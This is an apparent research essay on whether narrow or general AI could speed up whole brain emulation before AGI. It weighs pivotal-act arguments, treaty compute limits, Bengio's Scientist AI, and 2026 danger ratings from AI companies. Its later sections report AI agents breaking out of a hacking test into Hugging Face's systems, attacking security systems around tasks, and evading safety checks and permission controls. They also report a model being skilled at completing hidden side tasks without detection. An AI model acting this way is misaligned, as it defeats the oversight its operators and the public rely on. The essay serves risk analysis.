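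Supporters are counting on those people having good values. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that an uploaded person would be a mostly aligned AGI, but argues that they would also be very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity. In a discussion of MIRI's strategy, one reader argued that even the nicest person, given superhuman intelligence and millions of years to think, might destroy everyone by accident, for instance with a physics experiment. Another suggested uploading many people with different values and enhancing them slowly, so that none got far ahead of the others.

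Even if Yudkowsky is right that no weak AI can perform a pivotal act, weak AI might still bring emulation forward by decades. The objection to the emulation plan therefore needs a separate argument that weak AI can't do this.

### Why people have not done it already

Yudkowsky's third premise is about a contest in which anyone who tries to stop all other AGI projects faces people who want to continue and can respond. The obstacles to brain emulation are money, labour and missing knowledge, which do not adapt to a team's efforts as opponents would.

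Schons, Sandberg and the median neuroscientist in the 2025 survey all expect people to achieve brain emulation eventually, although their dates are far apart. Progress so far has not needed general AI. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Anton Arkhipov, an investigator at the institute, says that the past two decades brought improvements of several orders of magnitude in understanding gene expression and electrical behaviour in single cells. AI would mostly make emulation arrive sooner, so the premise applies differently. Weak means could be enough for a task that people have not done because it is too big. For example, nobody was going to hire enough people to proofread a mouse brain at the old rate. PATHFINDER greatly reduces the number needed, although a patient student could do everything it does.

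This defence covers only work that people already know how to do. If a project needs an AI to find a mechanism that its scientists could not, it relies on a system that can work out what people can't, which is the situation Yudkowsky describes.

Emulation also allows more practice than a pivotal act does. Yudkowsky points out that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all the processors, because people would notice. A failed emulation of a fish does little harm, and the team can try again. Proofreading programs can train on hundreds of thousands of past decisions, and a wrong join just wastes somebody's time. Emulating a human, the last stage, is harder because each attempt uses up a brain and the team will have had no earlier human emulation to learn from, but it could try again with another donor.

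Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organisation, made a general objection to the fifth premise in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He expects early transformative AI to learn small tasks with quick feedback and to combine these skills in large collaborative projects that at first involve many people. The zebrafish and MICrONS projects fit this description, though they used much weaker programs than the systems he had in mind.

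A commenter on Christiano's essay, who was not confident of the reading, took Yudkowsky to mean that a system trained on easy tasks will either be too weak to build nanotechnology or will have learned general intelligence and become lethal when somebody asks it to try. If Christiano is right, there is a third possibility, in which a project achieves something difficult even though none of its parts learns much beyond its own task. MICrONS produced a map and a predictive model this way, but nobody has yet shown that such parts can together produce an emulation.

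### Whether an AI good at neuroscience must be general

One reply is that some part of the project requires original science, and an AI that could do it would have to be pretty general. The main reason, given by a commenter on Critch's essay, is that scientists in every field form hypotheses, notice anomalies, judge which information is worth having and devise experiments. The human brain has no special machinery for any science, and the same abilities let people do all of them. An AI that learned to do these things in neuroscience would be well on its way to doing them in physics or weapons research.

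Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, argues in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023) that new science takes "laserlike focus" on the few questions that matter out of a vast number that don't. He expects that a system that directs its own thinking so strictly will be hard to keep from directing events outside it as well. He considers it far easier to repeat or slightly adjust what people already know.

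For today's tools, the red-car premise holds only between closely related tasks. Li and colleagues' specialist networks did much worse on merges in human tissue than in mouse tissue, which is close to driving red cars well but struggling with blue ones. Yudkowsky's own first example is AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of self-play. Its skill at Go doesn't help it play chess until its developers retrain it, and doesn't help with neuroscience at all.

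He also notes that since AlphaFold 2 appeared, critics ask less often how he knows that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. The program supports his view that a powerful mind could solve such problems, but it is a narrow tool, so it also counts against the idea that only a general mind can solve them. However, its developers could train it on well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Neuroscience has very few datasets of wiring and activity from the same animal, so the success may not carry over.

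The premise is correct for closely related tasks, and this matters for misuse, since a program that designs tags for brain receptors could also design poisons. But it would do so only because people chose to use it for that purpose.

Some evidence also supports Yudkowsky. The best open general model beat the specialist networks on merges in human tissue, so generality helped once the work moved beyond the training data. An undiscovered mechanism is much further beyond that data, because nobody can train a program on examples of something nobody has found. If a project needs many such discoveries, the argument that its AI must be general is a good one.

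The main uncertainty is how many new insights emulation needs. By Bensinger's distinction, Robin's idea for treating blindness was a small adjustment to existing knowledge. Much of the search for missing mechanisms may be similar, with the answer already published in a paper on another animal. But the milk reflex in rats took about twenty years to explain, which suggests that some of the search will be harder. Most of the other work doesn't need much generality. In Dalrymple's ranking, only the last item, mass manufacture without people, needed something close to a superintelligence.

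A commenter on Critch's earlier essay, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), suggested that developers make a potentially dangerous AI as weak as its job allows. One way would be to remove computer code from its training data. This rule would suit an emulation project, which would use specialist networks wherever it had labelled data and save the general model for questions on which they fail.

Bensinger doubts that dividing the work and putting people between the parts is enough. The goal could emerge from how several systems interact, and people who carry messages between them may not understand what they are helping to do. If they do physical work on an AI's instructions, the AI is in effect acting through them. This is a serious objection to Drexler's arrangement, but how far it applies depends on what the people know. The MICrONS staff who matched recorded cells to traced ones understood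 the purpose of each step, and the programs they used suggested no actions in the world. A laboratory that has spent years staining whatever molecules a language model recommends, and no longer follows the reasoning, would be much closer to the case Bensinger fears.

### Safe but too late

Yudkowsky's first premise is a stronger objection to the emulation plan than his others. He says the usual problem with proposals to use AI only for something safe is that rivals will destroy the world anyway. A sponge is passively safe, he notes, but building one doesn't stop them. Similarly, a neuron-tracing program could be safe and save ten years of neuroscience without changing what an AI company does next year.

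People often confuse this objection with the objection that the tools would be dangerous, which is about their abilities. The claim that the tools would be too weak to help in time is about whether one date falls before another. It can be true of software that could never hurt anyone, and also of dangerous tools that are too slow.

Suppose AGI arrives in 2040 and emulated researchers would need 20 years of their own time to do something useful about it. At djbinder's top speed for emulations, that takes four calendar years, so emulation would have to exist by 2036. To meet that date, research would have to run 2.2 times as fast from today on Schons's earliest baseline, 3.8 times on Sandberg's median baseline, and 9.9 times on the median neuroscientist's. If half the work on Sandberg's baseline is physical and no AI can speed it up, emulation arrives in 2045 at the earliest. The plan would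 then fail because emulation came too late, whether or not the AI tools were dangerous.

djbinder thinks the dates are not close. The earliest expert forecasts are for the mid-2040s, and most of those describe simulating a brain for a few seconds. He sees essentially no overlap between them and forecasts for AGI.

Another version of this objection is that a computer able to run an emulated person could also run some AI at least as capable as that person, because the emulation is itself such an AI. AI beyond human level would then exist before anyone could run emulations. That doesn't strictly follow, since developers would still have to find the right program. But AI companies spend their money on finding programs, and an emulation project has to finish a scan and a model as well as buy the processors. AI beyond human level probably would come first. Like the argument from dates, this is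 no reason to think that the tools for neuroscience are dangerous.

Christiano is more hopeful than Yudkowsky about how much AI can do before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He expects AI systems to be useful for proposing ideas, finding faults in them and suggesting changes well before any system can double the pace of AI research. He also thinks that in almost every field, checking research is much easier than producing it. Both points favour the emulation plan. A person can check a proposed cut between two neurons far faster than they could find it, and a team can test a rule for how synapses change on recordings that the program was not given.

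Christiano mainly has AI safety research in mind, though, and most of that is done on computers. He agrees with Yudkowsky that little time may pass between weak AI and very strong AI, and that AI could go from doing a tiny share of intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years. Researchers might make a lot of progress on safety in that time. Suppose that useful, safe AI exists for five years before AGI and triples the speed of emulation research throughout. The project would complete 15 years' worth of work, leaving 23 years' worth on Sandberg's median baseline and seven on Schons's earliest.

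Developers could try to stretch that period by stopping AI development at a useful level. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* sees this as the difficult part of any plan to use AI as a defence, because a system that can do research by itself may soon be followed by one far better than people. Emulation would need a longer stop than most such plans, since much of its pace depends on work with cells, gels and microscopes.

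### Many small changes in place of one act

Christiano and Critch both reject the first premise in its strict form. Christiano thinks aligned AI can lower the risk by advancing safety research, convincingly demonstrating that unaligned AI is dangerous, and using up opportunities that unaligned AI might have exploited to grow explosively. None of these has to be decisive by itself. He adds that existing states would see a laboratory powerful enough to impose its policy on the world as a mortal threat, and would respond.

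Critch's earlier essay is about what happens to an organisation that merely plans a pivotal act. It has to hire people willing to be hostile to everyone else, and they will find it hard to cooperate with outsiders or trust one another. Rivals who hear of the plan will fear an attack and speed up their own work. When the organisation has a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them. Critch thinks a company will develop other surprising abilities before AGI and can show them to neutral, influential outsiders, who will then help with regulation.

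*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts Yudkowsky's claim that nobody has found a weak pivotal act because there isn't one. It proposes a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each bring about part of the change. For example, several states and companies could each build part of a network that shuts down computers running rogue AI.

Emulation research fits this picture better than it fits Yudkowsky's. The zebrafish partners share their work, and no AI company has reason to fear an attack from them. The harms Critch lists would begin only if a project announced that its uploads would police everyone else. Emulated staff who published safety research would cause less alarm, but rivals would have to choose to use the research, so the plan would depend on the kind of cooperation it was supposed to make unnecessary.

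Critch's critics say that he underrates how hard cooperation is. One reply to the earlier essay was that he had listed the difficulties of acting alone without showing that they are worse than those of getting all the major governments to act together. Yudkowsky asked who would control Critch's shutdown network, and what would happen to countries that refused to let it monitor their computers. He complained that a vague plan sounds less frightening than a specific one. The uploading proposals are also vague about how copies of the best thinkers would "locally intervene" in another country's laboratory. Copies running at five times human speed would have roughly the means of a good intelligence agency. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* makes the same point about early AGI, which would probably have to hack rival projects and then monitor everyone. Such an attempt could fail, or escalate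 into nuclear conflict.

MIRI now puts more hope in governments. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, said in early 2024 that the institute had turned mainly to policy and communication, and that one aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. According to a footnote in his statement, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another of MIRI's leaders, think that humanity should enhance human minds, for example by uploading, and leave the problem of aligning AI to the smarter people who result, rather than attempt it at its present level of ability. Yudkowsky, who argued that no weak AI can do anything decisive, thus favours emulation, provided that the AI race is stopped first.

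A halt would remove the rivals, so the objection that safe tools arrive too late would no longer apply. A baseline date for emulation of 2064 or even 2125 would be tolerable, and each decade that narrow tools saved would shorten the time governments had to maintain the agreement. One reader of Bourgon's statement thought that work on uploading should start at once, so that trained researchers would be ready to use a pause that might not last. The same reader raised the harder question of when to halt. A later halt would give scientists better AI for neuroscience, but it would also make it more likely that somebody had already built something dangerous. The reader wondered whether developers could advance AI in neuroscience alone.

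## An AI trained only on biology: a proposed exception to a halt

In *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough*, a March 2023 article for Time magazine, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He said that if he could write the laws himself, he might exempt AIs trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet, and "not to the level where they start talking or planning". He would drop the exemption if it complicated the ban at all.

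When asked about the article soon afterwards, he said he was thinking of ways to make people more intelligent. His last-resort options included slicing and scanning a brain, simulating it, and then upgrading the upload or running it faster. He called this dangerous too, though far less lethal than AI. Emulation is therefore close to what he wanted the exemption for.

### What each condition removes

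Restricting an AI to biology keeps it from practising skills such as programming and hacking. The ban on internet text addresses a further risk. Yudkowsky thinks that to predict what people will write next, an AI has to learn how they plan, persuade others and reflect on their own thinking. He suspects that an AI good enough at this would start to do these things itself. Training data made up of DNA or recordings of neurons also contains no text about the AI's developers or about computers that can be switched off.

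The condition about talking and planning limits how far training may go, so someone has to watch for signs of either and stop in time. This is harder with a model that has no language, because testers cannot interview it and would have to infer planning from its behaviour, such as whether it gives up a small gain now for a larger one later.

Most of the tools that have helped brain mapping would qualify for the exception. PATHFINDER, the fly vision networks and the zebrafish forecasting models learned from images, film clips and recordings, and none of them plans. Co-Scientist, Robin and Kosmos would not qualify, because they depend on language models trained on text from the internet. The general model that beat the specialist networks on merge errors in human tissue would not qualify either.

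### A limit on computing instead of a limit on subject

Yudkowsky and Soares took a different approach in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They offer the draft as an illustration and say they are not well versed in international law. Its *Article IV* regulates AI by the amount of arithmetic used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), whatever subject the AI is trained on.

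The article bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to an international agency, which can monitor them and order a pause. A reported run counts as approved if the agency doesn't answer within 30 days. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. By a two-thirds vote, the agency's council could authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its head considers safe. These exceptions could allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

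The two proposals would treat the same AI models differently. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, or unit of training data. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of text, therefore took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The draft treaty would allow such a run after notice, but the 2023 exemption would exclude it because it used internet text. The genome model Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It fits the 2023 exemption fairly well because it was trained only on DNA, but under the treaty it would need a vote.

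Models of brain activity would rarely reach these limits, because recordings are much scarcer than the permitted computing. If each measurement of one neuron counts as a token, a model with a billion parameters could train on 1.7 trillion measurements before its developers had to report it. Collecting that many would mean recording a million mouse neurons 20 times a second for about 23 hours.

### What the exempt models could do for an emulation

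The strongest candidate is the network that MICrONS researchers trained on mouse vision. In 2025 they published it as a foundation model, which learns from a large body of data and which users can then adapt to new cases with a little more data. Its inputs are the film a mouse is watching, the direction of its gaze, and signs of alertness such as running and pupil size. A large shared core, trained on several mice, turns these inputs into general visual features, and a small set of numbers for each neuron converts the features into that neuron's activity.

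The researchers adapted the model to another mouse by keeping the core and fitting only the smaller parts. The model could also predict responses to kinds of images it wasn't trained on, such as moving dots. The researchers could predict something about each neuron's anatomical type from the numbers fitted to it.

Emulation needs the reverse prediction, from anatomy to the numbers that describe how each neuron responds. A scan of a dead brain gives only the anatomy, and at present the only way to get the numbers is to record the same animal while it is alive. Once enough animals have been both recorded and scanned, a second network could learn to estimate the numbers from scans, as "Lo-Fi Uploading" proposed. Even then, the result would describe how neurons respond to films over seconds, but not the mouse's memories or the rules by which its synapses change.

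Genome language models work like models of text, except that they predict the next letter of DNA. Doing this well requires learning patterns that evolution has preserved, so the models can often identify harmful mutations without being trained on examples of them. An emulation project could use one to predict how a person's gene variants alter a receptor, or to design a stretch of DNA that switches on a label in only one type of neuron. But a person's genome is nearly the same in every cell and contains no record of what the person has learned.

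| Work | AI that the 2023 exemption would allow | Left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing neurons | Specialist image networks | Repairing merges, checking unfamiliar tissue |
| Predicting activity | Foundation models of recorded neurons | Choosing stimuli, recording animals |
| Inferring activity from a scan | A network trained on animals both recorded and scanned | Collecting the paired data |
| Labelling molecules and cell types | Protein-design and genome models | Laboratory tests |
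| Finding a missing mechanism | None so far | Reading, guessing, designing the test |

The last row could mean a delay of several years. On Sandberg's median baseline, if half the work is physical, narrow tools that leave the search for missing mechanisms to people might save nine years, and AI that also helped with the search might save 15. By this rough estimate, excluding language models would delay emulation by about six years. A government that expected a halt to hold might accept that delay, but a project racing against AGI could not.

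### Cleaned facts, and why neuroscience is hard to clean

MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) describes how the institute would try to build something more useful if it had to. A weak AI would translate the facts in medical papers into a special-purpose language. Developers would then train a new AI on the translated facts alone, so that it never learned about human psychology, programming or, as far as possible, that a world outside medicine exists. Training on the papers themselves would be riskier, because they mention that world and reveal much about the people who wrote them.

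MIRI expects that such an AI would still need fairly general abilities to predict and steer. It therefore counts every skill against safety, some much more than others. Those that count most include programming, AI research, human psychology, predicting individual people, and the game theory of conflict. The developers would stop at the first warning sign of the kind that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus routinely showed in 2024. By then they might have cures for cancer and many diseases of ageing. Repeatedly patching the system until the sign disappeared would be worse than useless, because it would favour systems that hide their faults.

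The institute calls the idea "merely extremely dangerous", says it would trust about ten people at most to run such a project, and would prefer that nobody try it.

The plan is harder to carry out for neuroscience than for medicine, because neuroscience overlaps with several of the subjects that MIRI wants to remove. A rule for how cortical synapses change is also a learning algorithm, so studying it is close to AI research. A model of the circuits behind fear or trust is partly a model of human psychology. A finished emulation would predict a person's behavior better than anything else could.

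How much this matters depends on which of Byrnes's two routes a project takes. If the project measures each type of neuron and connects the parts without understanding them, the AI can work on ion channels, receptors and cell shapes, which are mostly chemistry. If the project works out what the circuits compute, the AI has to learn about learning and motivation. A biology-only AI is therefore safer on the first route, but Byrnes thinks that route will fail.

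The finished emulation would also break Yudkowsky's own condition, since an emulated person talks and plans. Some plans would produce the upload by training a large network on recordings of a brain, so a lawyer could not defend those uploads as copies that nobody trained. A treaty that exempted biological AI in order to get uploads would need a separate rule for the uploads.

### Can a system excel at one science and stay weak at the rest?

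MIRI thinks the separation can hold for a while but not indefinitely. It calls the facts of medicine "shadows cast by a larger world" and argues that an AI that keeps getting better at explaining them will eventually reason about that world. The disagreement is over how much useful work the AI can do before then.

In the debate that followed *AGI Ruin*, one participant suggested that an AI improving evenly at everything would surpass us at mathematics long before it surpassed us at deception, because our ancestors had to resist liars but never had to prove theorems. Sceptics replied that people fall for crude manipulation every day. One of them added that an AI able to design working nanotechnology would probably also be superhuman at hacking and able to model its operators. Another participant objected that this assumes the AI learns all these skills together, when developers might build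 one that is superhuman at nanotechnology and ordinary at everything dangerous. The sceptic agreed, but thought developers would have to monitor the AI's internal state and steer what it learned, not just confine it.

Neither side had much evidence about systems that do original science. Narrow programs such as AlphaFold don't settle the debate, because they had a clear target and plenty of examples, and the debate is about problems that have neither.

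*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to build a narrow AI deliberately. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues would have a general AI without goals generate artificial training examples in one chosen field. A second AI would learn only from those examples. If the field is far from persuasion and hacking, they argue, the second AI could be superhuman at its work and still be unable to escape human control by itself. If such systems are agents, they see two remaining risks. Several with complementary skills might collude, or one might find a way to create a more capable version of itself. An emulation project also couldn't use this method until the general AI existed.

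### Strength in one field can be enough for harm

Restricting what an AI knows does little to stop people who want to misuse it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes the usual model of a biological attack as a chain of steps in which someone forms an intention, comes up with an idea, turns the idea into data such as a genome, makes a living organism from the data, grows and tests it, and releases it. A model that designs biological sequences mainly helps with turning the idea into data. The later steps still require a laboratory and practical skill.

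Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that creating the novel organisms people fear most would require such design tools, not just a chatbot. Most of these tools are open source and have no safeguards. If that argument is right, Yudkowsky's exemption would cover the kind of AI that matters most for this threat, although he proposed it with a different threat in mind.

Some developers have taken precautions. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024) describes how the company assessed its protein program and tested screening on the public server, keeping the screening narrow to avoid blocking useful work. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data. That reduces what the released model can do, but others can download it and train it further.

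*AI and biosecurity* (2024) argues that voluntary assessment is insufficient because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, model developers often lack expertise in biosecurity, and there is no agreed standard for measuring the risk. It also argues that only a narrow set of advanced biological models currently warrants oversight. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* counts 1,196 biological AI models, 72 of them notable, so a rule that exempted or restricted all biological AI would treat many different programs the same way.

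Most neuroscience models, including those that trace axons or forecast brain activity, would fall outside that narrow set. An emulation project could restrict access to the molecule-design and genome models it borrowed from other parts of biology without slowing the rest of its work.

Neuroscience has its own kind of misuse, manipulating people, which safeguards against biological weapons would not catch. Researchers have used networks trained on mouse vision to calculate which picture should excite a chosen neuron most, then confirmed the effect in the mouse. Exciting a cell in the visual cortex is far from changing someone's mind, but the better a model predicts a human brain, the more useful it becomes to someone looking for a message that will produce fear or trust. The owner of an emulation could try arguments on a copy of a person until one worked.

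### Limiting the combination, or removing the goals

Transformer quotes Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research institute, who expects biologists to start sending their questions to AI agents that use a set of narrow tools. Each tool might qualify for an exemption even though the agent and its tools together had general knowledge, specialist skill and the ability to act.

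Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, proposed in 2025 to regulate AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, which is how he reads the letters of AGI. He thinks the main danger comes from systems that are strong in all three. Governments would use caps on computing and heavy legal liability to keep developers from building those systems, and would apply lighter rules to systems strong in only one or two.

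Aguirre's rule would leave an emulation project more tools than Yudkowsky's exemption does. PATHFINDER is strong in one respect. A general assistant that suggests mechanisms and waits for an answer is strong in two, so scientists could use it under supervision. Amodei's "virtual biologist", which directs experiments and invents methods, is strong in all three and would be forbidden. Cases in between are harder. If a laboratory connects the assistant to a robot and lets it choose the next hundred trials, the laboratory has increased the assistant's autonomy without anyone training a new model, so regulators would have to inspect what laboratories assemble as well as what developers train.

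Bengio and colleagues similarly say that an AI needs intelligence, goals, and affordances (the actions open to it) to escape human control. Removing any one should prevent most such disasters. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have broad intelligence but no goals, and could only give probabilities for answers.

The AI would have a world model, which explains the data in terms of causes and effects. An inference machine would then combine these explanations to estimate how likely an answer is. The system would keep no memory between questions in which a plan could persist. Its developers would train it towards a single correct probability for each question, so that it could not choose an answer for its effect on people.

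The weight of an explanation *h* after data *d* is

*P*(*h* | *d*) ∝ *P*(*d* | *h*) × 2⁻ᴸ

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the explanation. Suppose that in the simulated fish, the theory with a slow chemical signal takes 20 bits more to state than the theory without it. It starts out about a million times less likely. If each repeat of the flash gives a result four times as probable under the longer theory, ten independent repeats make the two equally likely, and further repeats favour the chemical signal.

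The narrow planner was weak because its list of explanations was fixed. This system's list is open-ended, but the system still has to come up with the chemical signal. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to finding every mountain in the world blind, with only an altimeter, because nothing reveals a peak until the searcher happens on a slope. They would at least supply every theory that scientists have already proposed. That might have been enough for Usnea, whose explanation involved a known class of chemicals, but it would have helped less with the milk reflex, where the important behaviour of the cells was unknown.

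More computing makes the inference machine more accurate, because it trains on examples that the world model generates. But computing cannot replace measurements that nobody has taken. If two rules for synaptic change fit all existing recordings equally well, even a perfect Scientist AI would report that it could not tell them apart, and people would have to run an experiment. The AI could help them choose which experiment to run, and Bengio and colleagues argue that good experimental design does not require an agent.

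They acknowledge that a user could ask the system for help with weapons or propaganda. Someone could also turn it into an agent with a simple program that repeatedly asks what an agent pursuing some goal would do next, carries out the answer and feeds back the result. A laboratory in a hurry might do this without bad intent, to keep its robots running overnight. They propose having another copy of the Scientist AI estimate the risk of each question and answer and block those above a threshold, backed by laws and treaties.

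The full system remains a research plan. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues intend to build only the guardrail, by training an existing frontier model further. That model would already have been trained on internet text, so it would not qualify for Yudkowsky's exemption.

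## General AI agents in 2026: dangerous by their makers' own measures, and what they have done for neuroscience

The Scientist AI is still a plan, but AI companies already sell general agents trained on internet text. The companies publish danger thresholds for these agents and estimates of how much research the agents do, so we can use them to test the objection to the emulation plan. The objection would be wrong if a general agent had sped up neuroscience enough to bring brain emulation forward by decades while its makers still considered it harmless. If agents become dangerous first, the objection holds so far, at least for this kind of AI.

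### OpenAI's Critical level for hacking

OpenAI uses a set of rules called the Preparedness Framework to decide which models need extra safeguards. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking ability High, the level below Critical. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the first of its models at that level. A model counts as Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

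- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
- Given only a broad aim, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI made a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

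These examples involve a few products, but the first condition requires "many" systems, so outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for part of the judgement. The company had little reason to exaggerate, though, because the rating delayed OpenAI's release.

OpenAI says it has to guard against criminals using Astra and against unauthorised actions by Astra itself. The second danger is close to Salamon's worry about powerful systems with wrong goals. An AI that can break into many well-protected systems without help would be hard to call passively safe, although the threshold is about hacking and does not establish that the model could cause a worldwide catastrophe.

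In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, so the agents that broke in did not have a Critical rating. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives this incident and Astra's hacking ability as the two reasons for stronger monitoring and containment. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back one large training run until 28 August.

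OpenAI also tested whether its models would attack the security systems around a task instead of solving the task. Without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of simulated tests and Astra never did. This is encouraging, because the more capable model behaved better. But OpenAI designed the test after the incident to catch the kind of behaviour it already knew about, and Astra may behave differently in situations that nobody has thought to simulate.

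### Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, defined in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could do the work of the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

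Three weeks later it reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in these tests. It did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and these weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce experts.

CB-2 matters more to the emulation plan than the hacking threshold does. The hardest job that narrow tools leave to people is finding a mechanism that is missing from every model, which also takes rare expertise in biology. An AI that could do this job well would probably be near or past CB-2. For the same reason, a model below CB-2 may well be unable to do what an emulation project needs from a general AI. A model could still reason well about synapses without reaching CB-2 if its developers had kept it ignorant of viruses and toxins.

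Some of the tests overlap with work on emulation. In one of Anthropic's automated tests for CB-2, the model has to predict which versions of a virus's protein shell will package properly. The virus, AAV, is harmless, and neuroscientists use it to carry genes into brain cells. An AI that was good at these predictions could help a project like E11 Bio's, which used viruses to deliver its barcodes.

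Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on how the company words it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological weapons in August 2026. He objects that the new wording covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts, not other routes to such a weapon. He also finds it odd that the company leaves hacking out of its core list of threats. Anthropic reports no sign that Opus 5.5 can develop new kinds of attack, but its list has no equivalent of the Critical rating, so a model's official danger rating depends partly on which company made it.

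Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low because of recent incidents in hacking tests. In under 0.01 per cent of the outputs Anthropic monitored, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety checks or broken permission controls. Anthropic says the model did this to finish the user's task and found no sign that it was pursuing a goal of its own. However, the model was also among the best Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which the company takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

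### How much AI research the models do

AI companies use their models most heavily on their own research, so their self-reported figures show what general agents can do for a science with plenty of money and staff.

OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the goal, though Fortune (2026) noted that this was by OpenAI's own metrics. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked, but running time is only weak evidence of how much useful research they completed.

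The agents still needed a lot of help. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set priorities, chose which ideas to pursue and decided when to scale up or stop. The agents mostly ran experiments and helped interpret them. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

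Anthropic's main figure uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where it would work without people, finding the problem and deciding what work to do. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, and at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* puts the starting share Claude led at under 1 per cent in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* puts it at 1 per cent in March. No part of the work reached AL5. Anthropic produced the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages.

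Anthropic tests whether AI can substitute for its researchers and whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's development work. It concludes that Opus 5.5 remains "far from substituting" for its scientists and engineers, and its internal measures show no sustained doubling.

Amdahl's law helps to explain how both findings can be true. If AI did the 26 per cent instantly and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would also require the remaining 74 per cent to go about 1.5 times as fast. This treats shares of work as shares of time, which is only roughly right. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that AI is worst at to become the bottleneck, along with computing power.

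METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined Opus 5.5 before its release. It asked whether the model would now dramatically speed up Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so during the model's development (METR, 2026). The testers had ten working days of access and used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic reports that outside testing agreed with its conclusion. METR was not paid, but Anthropic could review and edit the published summary.

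A factor of two is about what emulation needs on Sandberg's median baseline, where saving 20 years requires research to go 2.1 times as fast. AI research should be easier to speed up this much than neuroscience, because agents can run most experiments on computers and do not have to wait for neurons to grow. If Anthropic cannot yet double its pace with tens of thousands of agents, a neuroscience laboratory is unlikely to do so with the same models. The later baselines need only 1.3 to 1.4 times the present pace, which agents might provide without crossing Anthropic's research threshold, but those savings would come too late for anyone who wants emulation before AGI.

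### What the same models have done in neuroscience

There is much less public evidence of what general agents have done for neuroscience. The most direct comparison is still Li and colleagues' proofreading test, in which specialist image networks easily beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking ability High, but a much smaller program is better than it at proofreading, which takes up most of the human labour in brain mapping.

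Kirgis and colleagues found that agents doing AI research were also weak at the kind of judgement neuroscience would need from them. Kosmos's results on connectomes mostly repeated what people had already described.

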